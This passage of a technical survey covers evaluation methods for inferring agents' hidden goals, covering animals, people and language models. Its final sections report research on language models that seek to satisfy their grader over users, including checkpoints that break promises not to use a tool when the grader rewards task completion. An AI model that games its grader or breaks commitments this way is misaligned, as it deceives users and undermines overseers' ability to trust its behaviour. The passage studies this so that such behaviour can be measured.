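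$$V_t(z)=\pi_z(a_t\mid s_t)\,\max_{z'}P(z\mid z')\,V_{t-1}(z')$$

The algorithm records which $z'$ was best for each $z$ at each step. At the end it takes the goal with the highest $V_T$ and follows these records back to the start.

The agent in the corridor steps towards its goal 88% of the time and keeps its goal with probability 0.9. Its goal is the right-hand end for five steps and the left-hand end for the next five. A method fitted without labels returns the two goals as A and B.

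| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Move | Right | Right | Right | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Decoded goal | B | B | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |

The decoder treats the left move at step 4 as a slip because a slip divides the probability of the sequence by about 7, while switching to the other goal and back would divide it by 81. It treats the four left moves at the end as the result of a goal switch because four slips would divide the probability by nearly 3,000, while a single switch divides it by 9. The decoder places this switch one step late because the agent slipped at step 6, just after changing goals.

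To score the result, the researcher has to match the decoded labels, A and B, to the true goals, left and right. Matching A to left and B to right gives an error of 0.1, while the opposite matching gives 0.9. With more goals, researchers can count how often each label coincides with each true goal and choose the one-to-one matching with the most agreement. Standard assignment algorithms find this matching quickly even for long lists of goals.

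Choosing the matching on the test data makes the method look more accurate than it is, particularly when there is little data. A decoder that guesses at random between two states at each of the ten steps has an expected error of 0.50, but this drops to 0.38 if the researcher picks the better matching afterwards. Fixing the matching with separate labelled data is safer. Seo and Unhelkar did this in the IDIL experiments by training with labels for 20% of the demonstrations.

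The Hamming distance has other weaknesses. If a mouse explores for 90% of its time in a maze, a decoder that labels every step "explore" has an error of only 0.1, even though it detects no changes of goal. The score also doesn't distinguish a decoder that is three steps late at each of ten switches from one that makes 30 isolated errors, though the first gives a far better account of what the animal did. Finally, choosing the most probable goal separately at each step minimizes the expected Hamming distance, which decoding the most probable sequence doesn't always do.

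### Better policies without better decoding

Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on two simulated teammates, Alice and Rob, in two tasks. Movers is the box-moving game. In Cleanup, each player can carry trash bags alone, so the two do best when they target different bags. The table gives the results for Alice. The "Random" policy gives every action the same probability whatever the goal. Seo and Unhelkar either supplied the switching rule or had BTIL learn it from the data.

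| Task | Switching rule | Policy | Policy divergence | Decoding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | Known | Random | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Movers | Known | BTIL, 20 labelled demonstrations | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Movers | Known | BTIL, 180 unlabelled ones added | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Movers | Learned | Random | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Movers | Learned | BTIL, 20 labelled demonstrations | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Movers | Learned | BTIL, 180 unlabelled ones added | 0.04 | 0.30 |
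| Cleanup | Known | Random | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Cleanup | Known | BTIL, 20 labelled demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup | Known | BTIL, 180 unlabelled ones added | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With a known switching rule in Movers, 20 labelled demonstrations halve the policy divergence but don't improve decoding. This is partly because the random-policy baseline already identifies the goal correctly 71% of the time using only the switching rule, which depends on what is happening in the task. Once the teammates have picked up a box, for example, the next target is presumably a place to drop it.

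The other part is probably that 20 demonstrations leave most of the policy table empty. They contain at most 4,000 steps, while Movers has nearly 195,000 combinations of state and goal. For a combination that never occurred, BTIL's table gives each of the six actions a probability of 17%. With the prior that Seo and Unhelkar used, a single recorded action raises that action to 55% and lowers each of the others to 9%. Suppose that in some state the demonstrations include one upward move by someone going for the first box, and no moves by anyone going for the second. If Alice moves in any other direction from there, the decoder treats this as evidence of almost two to one for the second box, only because the demonstrations contain less data on that goal in that state. The policy divergence doesn't reflect this problem because its weights come from the training data.

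Seo and Unhelkar offer a different explanation for a similar case in Cleanup, where behavioural cloning decoded slightly better than BTIL despite learning a slightly worse policy. They write that the divergence covers the entire state space, while the decoding error covers only states in the test set. But a divergence weighted by training counts doesn't cover the entire state space either.

When BTIL has to learn the switching rule too, the policy divergence in Movers stays about the same (0.04 instead of 0.05), while the decoding error doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. The divergence compares the policies for a given goal, so it doesn't measure errors in the switching rule. The switching rule is also much harder to learn, because it depends on the state, the current goal and both players' actions. Its table has about 35 million entries, even after Seo and Unhelkar simplified it to avoid needing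 some 5 terabytes of memory, and the training data contain at most 40,000 steps. Where the table has no data, all five goals are equally probable at the next step, whatever the current goal, so the decoder effectively loses the information from the player's earlier behaviour.

More labels don't always improve both scores. In a further test with 200 labelled demonstrations and a known switching rule, BTIL's policy divergence fell to 0.03 for both players, but its decoding errors were 0.18 for Alice and 0.23 for Rob, higher than with 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled demonstrations. An adversarial method called MAGAIL decoded Rob's goals better than BTIL, with an error of 0.20, although its policy divergence was 0.19, worse than the random policy's 0.14 in the main test. Seo and Unhelkar give no spread for these results, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap in policy divergence between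 BTIL and MAGAIL is large.

A third common score is the reward that the recovered policy earns, and a method can score higher on it while decoding hidden goals less accurately. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) compares BTIL with DTIL, which uses neural networks and practises in the environment. In a version of Movers where each player sees only part of the scene, the simulated experts scored −99. DTIL matched them when it had labels for 20% of the demonstrations, while BTIL scored −150, no better than behavioural cloning. But BTIL identified the experts' goals at 90% of steps, compared with 78% for DTIL.

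The paper attributes BTIL's low reward to errors that compound when BTIL chooses the actions. When it decodes expert behaviour, the experts' actions determine which states it sees, and those states are mostly familiar. BTIL might therefore be the better choice for inferring what people are trying to do in a task this small, but DTIL is the better choice for an artificial teammate.

### Asking people for their goals

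Because people's goals are private, unlike those of simulated agents, Seo and Unhelkar had to collect labels from the players themselves. They recruited 33 people at Rice University to play Movers and Cleanup in a web browser as Alice, with an AI program as Rob. Whenever five steps had passed since the last freeze, or anyone had picked up or dropped something, the game froze the action buttons until the player clicked on their current destination. Players could also open the selection screen themselves. A red circle marked the chosen destination, and players could pick up or drop things only there, which discouraged careless answers.

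After practice rounds, the study produced 66 labelled games of Movers and 99 of Cleanup. On average, the players selected a destination 14.9 times in a Movers game of 68 steps and 9.7 times in a Cleanup game of 40 steps. BTIL trained on two thirds of the games, which included learning the switching rule, and decoded the rest. Nobody knows the players' true policies, so the study could score BTIL only on decoding error.

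| Training games with labels | Error in Movers | Error in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| None (random policy) | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Reducing the labels from 100% to 20% lowers decoding accuracy by only 6 percentage points in Movers and 12 in Cleanup. In Movers, BTIL also decoded people's goals better than those of the simulated Alice, which it got wrong 30% of the time. People may be more consistent. The simulated players in Movers must have acted rather randomly, since a random policy diverged from theirs by only 0.14. It would diverge by about 0.45 from a player who always took the same one of six actions in each situation.

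The procedure probably makes decoding easier than it would be in ordinary life. A player who has to name a destination every few steps, and can't pick anything up elsewhere, is likely to hold clearer goals and stick to them. The labels between selections are also correct only if players pressed the button whenever they changed their minds.

### Scores for rewards and predictions

Methods that infer rewards need further scores. One is expected value difference, the error measure in PRISM's frustration gridworld:

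$$\mathrm{EVD}_z=V^{\pi_z}_{r_z}-V^{\hat\pi_z}_{r_z}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{r}$ is the long-run value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. It ignores mistakes that cost nothing, which makes it a sensible score for anyone who wants to use the policy. But the result depends on where the agent starts. Sheng and colleagues report one version that apparently averages over all states and another for the starting states. For the "abandon" goal, PRISM's advantage over a single reward fitted with the same solver is 5.6 against 6.7 on the first version and 6.0 against 9.2 on the second.

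Researchers should also check which point in training a reported reward comes from. Seo and Unhelkar evaluated IDIL and the methods they compared it with every 20,000 steps, and reported the highest reward on each learning curve. The comparison is fair because they did this for every method, but an observer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify the best point to stop training.

Reward correlation compares the inferred and true reward maps. Adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all doesn't affect it, but potential-based shaping does. Suppose an agent takes four steps to a goal and the true rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a shaping term worth 10 at the second state changes them to 9, −10, 0 and 1. The behaviour is identical, but the correlation is only 0.09. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the method chose a different one of the many rewards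 that fit the behaviour.

Held-out log-likelihood needs no truth at all, so it is the usual score for real animals. Averaged over steps, it is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_z p(z_t=z\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z)$$

The goal probabilities may depend on the current state and everything before it, but not on the action being predicted, which is why PRISM's scores are hard to interpret. Because the formula sums over goals, a model can score well by predicting behaviour even if its goals don't resemble the agent's. A model can also do well at segmentation or reward recovery but poorly at the other, as one version of SWIRL did in its simulated test.

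### How many goals?

Researchers often choose the number of goals at which the held-out score stops improving, but this may never happen. The table gives PRISM's average log-likelihood per step for the mouse labyrinth and the recordings of people operating a robot arm.

| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
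| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues use three goals for the labyrinth, partly because seeking water and going home are the only two explicit events, and partly to match SWIRL. They also say the score levels off from four goals. It rises more slowly after the third goal, but the fourth still adds 0.06, the fifth 0.04 and the sixth 0.02. For the robot arm, they chose four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. Both are reasonable choices about what is useful to look at, but the likelihood doesn't determine either number.

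Overfitting would eventually stop the rise, but the labyrinth data contain 119,000 steps, and with six goals the training score (−0.51) is still almost the same as the held-out score. Extra goals can keep improving the held-out score because they make up for anything the policies leave out. If a mouse tends to alternate left and right turns while exploring, a model whose policies depend only on the current junction can predict this better with two "explore" goals, one for after a left turn and one for after a right turn, even though the mouse has only one.

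SWIRL's score for the labyrinth levelled off beyond four modes, but Ke and colleagues preferred three for simplicity. For mice in an empty arena they chose five, saying that the score had reached a plateau. But five was the largest number they showed, so the score might have risen further with more modes.

A simulation could make such decisions less arbitrary. Researchers could generate data from the fitted three-goal model, fit that data with one to six goals, and compare the resulting curve with the one from the real data. If the simulated curve flattens at three goals and the real one keeps climbing, three goals with these policies are not enough to explain the behaviour. The model may need another goal or a better description of how the animal pursues the existing ones, so the next step would be to give the policies more memory and check whether the two curves become more similar.

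### Checking goals without labels

Nobody can label a mouse's goals, but some events should coincide with them. For example, the ends of SWIRL's "water" and "home" segments coincide with visits to the port and the entrance, respectively. Sheng and colleagues find a similar pattern with PRISM.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models learn from location data that includes the visits. SWIRL can learn that the mouse behaves differently after reaching the port and put a boundary there, regardless of the mouse's goal. Researchers can also easily be too generous when they judge segments they have already seen. Ke and colleagues count some "home" segments as valid although the mouse never reached the entrance, because it got within a junction or two. That may well be right, but a researcher should set such a rule before seeing the segments, and then check how often randomly shifted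 segments would pass. A more independent check would use something the model never receives, such as whether the port gave a drop on a particular visit.

Neural signals are independent in this sense. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) compares inferred rewards with dopamine in the empty-arena recordings that SWIRL also used. It represents the behaviour as 159 sequences of short actions such as grooming and sniffing. The team that made the recordings had found that a simulated agent could reproduce the mice's transitions between actions when dopamine served as its reward, so a reward inferred from behaviour should resemble the dopamine signal.

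Dopamine varies even when the mouse makes the same transition, so the method, DistIRL, infers a distribution of rewards for each transition. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. DistIRL also requires the expert's return to be at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given threshold. The learner is risk-sensitive and, in the main experiments, focuses on its worst outcomes.

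In a small gridworld, this let DistIRL detect an uncertain reward that the agent mostly avoided. The agent could go to a reliable prize or to one that varied, and it chose the reliable one in nine runs out of ten. DistIRL correctly inferred that both prizes were valuable and that one varied, while a Bayesian method that matched only average returns missed the variability. But DistIRL succeeded by assuming that the agent dislikes risk. The same ten runs would also fit an agent that is indifferent to risk and likes the second prize slightly less.

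For the mice, the average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3. A method with a single fixed reward per transition did somewhat worse. The inferred distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than the Bayesian method's were. Wu and colleagues had chosen a skewed family of distributions because they expected dopamine to be skewed, so some of this match comes from the assumption. (They call the signal left-skewed when they justify the choice and often right-skewed when they describe the results.)

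A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred reward accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Dopamine is thought to act as a teaching signal, which need not equal the reward, so even a correct inferred reward might not match it perfectly. It would be more useful to compare this correlation with the one between dopamine and how often the mouse makes each transition. An inferred reward may only encode these frequencies, so if dopamine is higher for common transitions, an IRL method can find a correlation without learning anything about motivation. DistIRL also infers one reward for the whole record, so it can't test whether the mouse's goals changed. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the unique true reward.

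### A recommended set of tests

A convincing evaluation would start with a simulated agent whose goals, policies and switching rule are known, and with about as much data as the real study has. Policy divergence should appear separately for each goal, with weights from held-out data, so that an error in a rare goal is visible. Researchers should then decode the goals four times:

| | True switching rule | Learned switching rule |
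|---|---|---|
| True policy | Lowest error the task allows | Cost of a poor switching rule |
| Learned policy | Cost of a poor policy | Error in practice |

BTIL's results cover only the bottom row. Without the top row, we can't tell whether an error of 0.15 in Movers is a failure of the method or the lowest error any method could reach with such erratic players. A second simulated agent should break one of the method's assumptions, for instance by having a long memory or changing its goal gradually, since a real animal will probably break several.

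On real recordings, I'd put the remaining effort into four tests:

1. Predict withheld actions using only the current state and earlier events, and compare the score with a single-goal model that has the same amount of memory.
2. Collect labels for a small share of the record where possible. Use some to match the names of the goals and the rest to measure decoding error for each goal, alongside the error from always guessing the most common one.
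3. Compare the decoded goals with an event or neural signal that played no part in the fit, and with the same goals shifted randomly in time.
4. If the method infers rewards, change the environment. Block a corridor or move the water port, and see whether planning with the old rewards predicts the new routes better than the old action probabilities do.

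## Inferring the goals of people and of AI models

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers use goal inference in two ways. An AI assistant can infer what a person wants while allowing for the person's mistakes, and people can infer what an AI model is trying to do from its behaviour.

### Helping someone whose goal is uncertain

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share an objective that only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the objective, and its estimate depends on how it models the person's mistakes. For example, the agent in the corridor went right three times and left once. If helping at the wrong end wastes 20 steps and waiting for clearer evidence uses 2, an assistant that assumes $\beta=1$ gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.98 and expects to waste only 0.4 steps by helping there at once. An assistant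 that allows for both values of $\beta$ gives that goal a probability of 0.83 and expects to waste 3.4 steps, so it does better to wait.

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually intractable. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, simplify it by fixing a model of the person. In their method, CLIPS, the person makes a plan for both parties, follows their own part of it, and sometimes says part of it aloud. The plan is a Boltzmann policy $\pi$ over both parties' actions, with a prior over $\beta$. The assistant computes

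$$p(g,\pi\mid\text{record})\;\propto\;p(g)\,p(\pi\mid g)\prod_t \pi(a^h_t\mid s_t)\,p(u_t\mid s_t,\pi)$$

where $a^h_t$ is the person's action and $u_t$ is what they say, if anything. To score an instruction, CLIPS simulates the plan, picks out a few important actions, and uses a language model to compute how probable the sentence is as a way of requesting them. If someone asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS favours the key that fits a sensible plan for a likely goal.

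The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because the person didn't choose them. If the assistant counted them, it might infer from its own inactivity that the person wanted something that required no help.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four possible gems and 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible tasks. They also showed the gem puzzles to 100 people. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal, the precision of the help chosen in the gem puzzles, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS's plan.

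| Method | True goal, gems | Precision of help, gems | Plan length, gems | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |

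Inferring the goal from actions alone was barely better than guessing among the four gems, but actions helped a lot when combined with an ambiguous instruction. The test favours CLIPS somewhat, because the simulated person follows the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The scores don't show whether CLIPS estimated $\beta$ correctly. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, saw only the final frame of each animation, and its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

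CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals and plans it considers. In one puzzle, it unlocks a door that leads to both likely gems rather than one that leads to a single gem. Its plans don't include asking questions, although that would often be the easiest way to find out the person's goal.

### A language model in place of the planner

CLIPS still needs a planner that knows the rules of the environment. BIP-ALM, the method introduced in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gets the action probabilities from a language model instead. It first converts video and text into a symbolic description of the scene and the person's actions. The language model, fine-tuned on examples of household activity, then estimates how probable those actions would be for each combination of goal and belief, and BIP-ALM uses Bayes' rule to compare the combinations.

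They tested it on a benchmark of 600 two-option questions about 134 simulated videos of people looking for objects at home. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, then checks some kitchen cabinets. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. She is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass, because she has already had a chance to take the glass.

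BIP-ALM significantly outperformed GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which made large, systematic errors. But many of the questions are easier than full joint inference. All 300 belief questions state a hypothetical goal, and 75 of the 300 goal questions state a belief. As in the cupboard example, fixing one unknown makes the other much easier to infer. The other 225 goal questions require the observer to work out what the person believes from what they have seen.

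The language model also learns how people in its training data typically act. It could capture habits that a planner would miss, but it doesn't estimate how consistent a particular person is. An assistant helping someone unusually forgetful would need to adjust the learned policy to that person.

A Boltzmann policy compares the chosen action with all the alternatives, which are easy to list in a maze but not in ordinary life. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to propose and evaluate alternative actions, and another component to estimate the desire, risk and physical effort that each involves. According to the paper, standard tests of inverse planning usually supply this information in advance.

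A simpler approach is to ask a language model for the goal directly, as in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). In one example, the model narrowed 21 candidate goals to 8. In another, it rated all the candidates equally likely on the grounds that a single action didn't distinguish them. Equal ratings can be sensible, but this approach doesn't estimate a policy for the observed agent, so an observer can't check what the model assumed about the agent's mistakes.

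### Recovering the reward behind a language model's training

When the observed agent is a language model, researchers can train it on a known reward and test whether IRL recovers that reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) did this with models trained to avoid toxic language. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied IRL to a language model moving through a grid.

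| Work | State | Action | Reward or value | How choices depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Prompt and text so far | Next token | A weighted sum of features of the text | Preferred text should score higher by a margin |
| Bou and colleagues | Prompt | Whole completion | A weighted sum of features of the completion | Logistic choice with a fixed temperature |
| Okcu and colleagues | Position, key and door | A move | A weighted sum of features of the next state | Boltzmann policy with $\beta=1$ |

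Joselowitz and colleagues took two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and trained them with rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then used IRL to search for a reward that scored non-toxic text from each trained model above toxic text from its original version. On held-out sentences labelled by people, the recovered rewards matched the labels 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

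These figures don't measure how closely the recovered rewards match the training reward. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. Comparing toxic with non-toxic text also directs the method towards toxicity. An auditor who didn't already suspect that a model's training concerned toxicity would have a much harder problem.

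Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%. The original reward lowered it only to 22.2%, so its result was easy to match.

Eight versions of the reward saved during one IRL run classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the versions, but it leaves an auditor less certain about what the model was trained to do.

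Bou and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a variational posterior over the reward weights. Their data are pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. Neither model chose between the two completions, so it may seem odd to treat each pair as a preference. But there is a good reason to do so. Training of this kind usually maximizes the reward minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy for that objective is

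$$\pi_E(o\mid p)\;\propto\;\pi_B(o\mid p)\,\exp\big(R(o)/\kappa\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $o$ is a completion, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_E$ and $\pi_B$ are the trained and original models. Given two completions in random order, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the trained model wrote $o_1$:

$$P(o_1\text{ from }\pi_E)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(R(o_1)-R(o_2))/\kappa\big)}$$

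This has the same form as the logistic model that Bou and colleagues fit. If training reached its optimum, we can therefore infer differences in reward from the pairs, but only relative to $\kappa$, because doubling both the reward and $\kappa$ changes nothing.

On the toxicity task, the recovered reward ranked the trained model's completion higher in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a helpfulness task, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models. When the team added irrelevant keywords to prompts, the posterior's uncertainty distinguished the altered cases with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored below 0.6.

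Bou and colleagues also divided the data into five rounds and updated the posterior after each one. When they retrained the original 1-billion-parameter model on the reward from the first round, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. A reward that ranks existing text reasonably well can still be a poor training target, because training leads the model to produce text unlike anything in the data.

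The narrowing posterior is weaker evidence that the reward became more identifiable than Bou and colleagues suggest. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if the one-batch and five-round versions saw the same pairs, any difference between them comes from the approximation. The difference is also small for each weight. The five-round procedure lowered the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which measures the posterior's total spread, from −196 to −897. If there is one weight for each of the model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

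### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, come closer to joint estimation, because they fit both $\beta$ and the goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than guessing at random does. For a known utility function $U$ and a choice among $n$ actions at each step,

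$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac1n\Big]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum entropy policy for $U$. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. So does one that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

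If the utility function is unknown, the method also maximizes over a set of candidate functions. In a gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell because a larger target is easier to reach. MEG with an unknown utility stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, as if only that part were the goal.

An agent whose hidden goal changes can look aimless. At one junction, mice turn left on 90% of trips to water and 20% of trips home. If half the trips are for water, an observer who knows the goal of each trip gets an average MEG of 0.28, while an observer who pools the trips sees 55% left turns and gets 0.005. MacDermott and colleagues make the related point that the goal-directedness of an AI system that follows instructions is fully visible only if the instruction is among the variables measured.

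MEG also depends heavily on the choice of other variables. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so we would learn very little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the words it writes. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the environment, so MEG can't be measured from most existing recordings.

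### Language models in gridworlds

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate text-based grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the optimal ones. In grids where a key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

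An IRL method might infer that the agent likes keys even if the agent only believes that it needs the key, or has learned a habit from puzzles in which keys are useful. Arghal and colleagues argue that the strong assumptions under which experiments can identify an agent's goal, such as perfect generalisation to new environments, are unlikely to hold for language models. They therefore also train small classifiers, called probes, to decode the agent's knowledge of the grid and its plans from its internal activations.

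Okcu and colleagues combine probes with IRL, using the same model and a grid with a useful key. The probes estimate what the agent believes about its situation, and IRL uses the agent's moves to estimate how much it values each state. They define the belief–action gap as the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its estimated belief. Across 3,194 decisions, this gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned in text about its next move to 0.27 afterwards, although the probes became less accurate at locating the agent.

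Some of this gap may reflect errors in the inferred values, especially before reasoning. Those values predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. More direct evidence comes from three examples in which the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway.

The study covers goals, beliefs and actions, but estimates them in separate stages with $\beta$ fixed. Neither this study nor the toxicity studies let the model's goal change during an episode.

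### Making two goals come apart

A model trained by reinforcement learning might try to do what its users and developers intend, or it might try to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its work. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals lead to the same actions. Each observation multiplies the odds between the goals by 1, so no number of observations can show which goal the model has. If the grader instead rewarded the opposite of what the user wanted, and a model with either goal followed it 90% of the time, a single action would multiply the odds in favour of the goal it served by 9.

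Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create such a conflict by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune it on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe what the grader and another party want. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

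$$\Delta=\log\frac{x}{1-x}-\log\frac{y}{1-y}$$

where $x$ is how often the first copy uses the style that it thinks the grader prefers, and $y$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which it thinks users prefer.

Telling the model only about the grader isn't enough, because a model that wants to please users might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Early experiments found this kind of transfer. If the prompt states the conflict, the model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the tester wants.

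To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the target in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

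They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, while the relative influence of the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then either break the promise or fail the task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
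|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A larger $\Delta$ can mean that the model cares more about the grader, but in a Boltzmann model a higher $\beta$ with the same goals also increases $\Delta$, because every difference in value then has more effect. A higher $\beta$ alone can't explain these figures, though. The early checkpoint was more likely to keep its promise than break it under both beliefs, and multiplying all its log-odds by 5.6, enough to produce the later $\Delta$, would make it even more likely to do so. The late checkpoint would then break its promise about 9% of the time under one belief and less than 1% under the other. Assuming that the fine-tuning worked equally well on both checkpoints, the values behind the model's choices must have changed as well.

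That assumption is difficult to check. Models don't always recall the documents during a task, and the team had to adjust the method extensively to get reliable results. Finding no effect in a new model might therefore only mean that the fine-tuning failed. Fine-tuning could also change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they considered, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, adequately accounted for the trend, but it comes from a single training run.

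The method compares the influence of two named parties and doesn't recover a full reward function or policy. It also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Researchers might be able to separate these by teaching the model that the grader still scores its work but that nobody will use the scores to change it, then testing whether it still sides with the grader.
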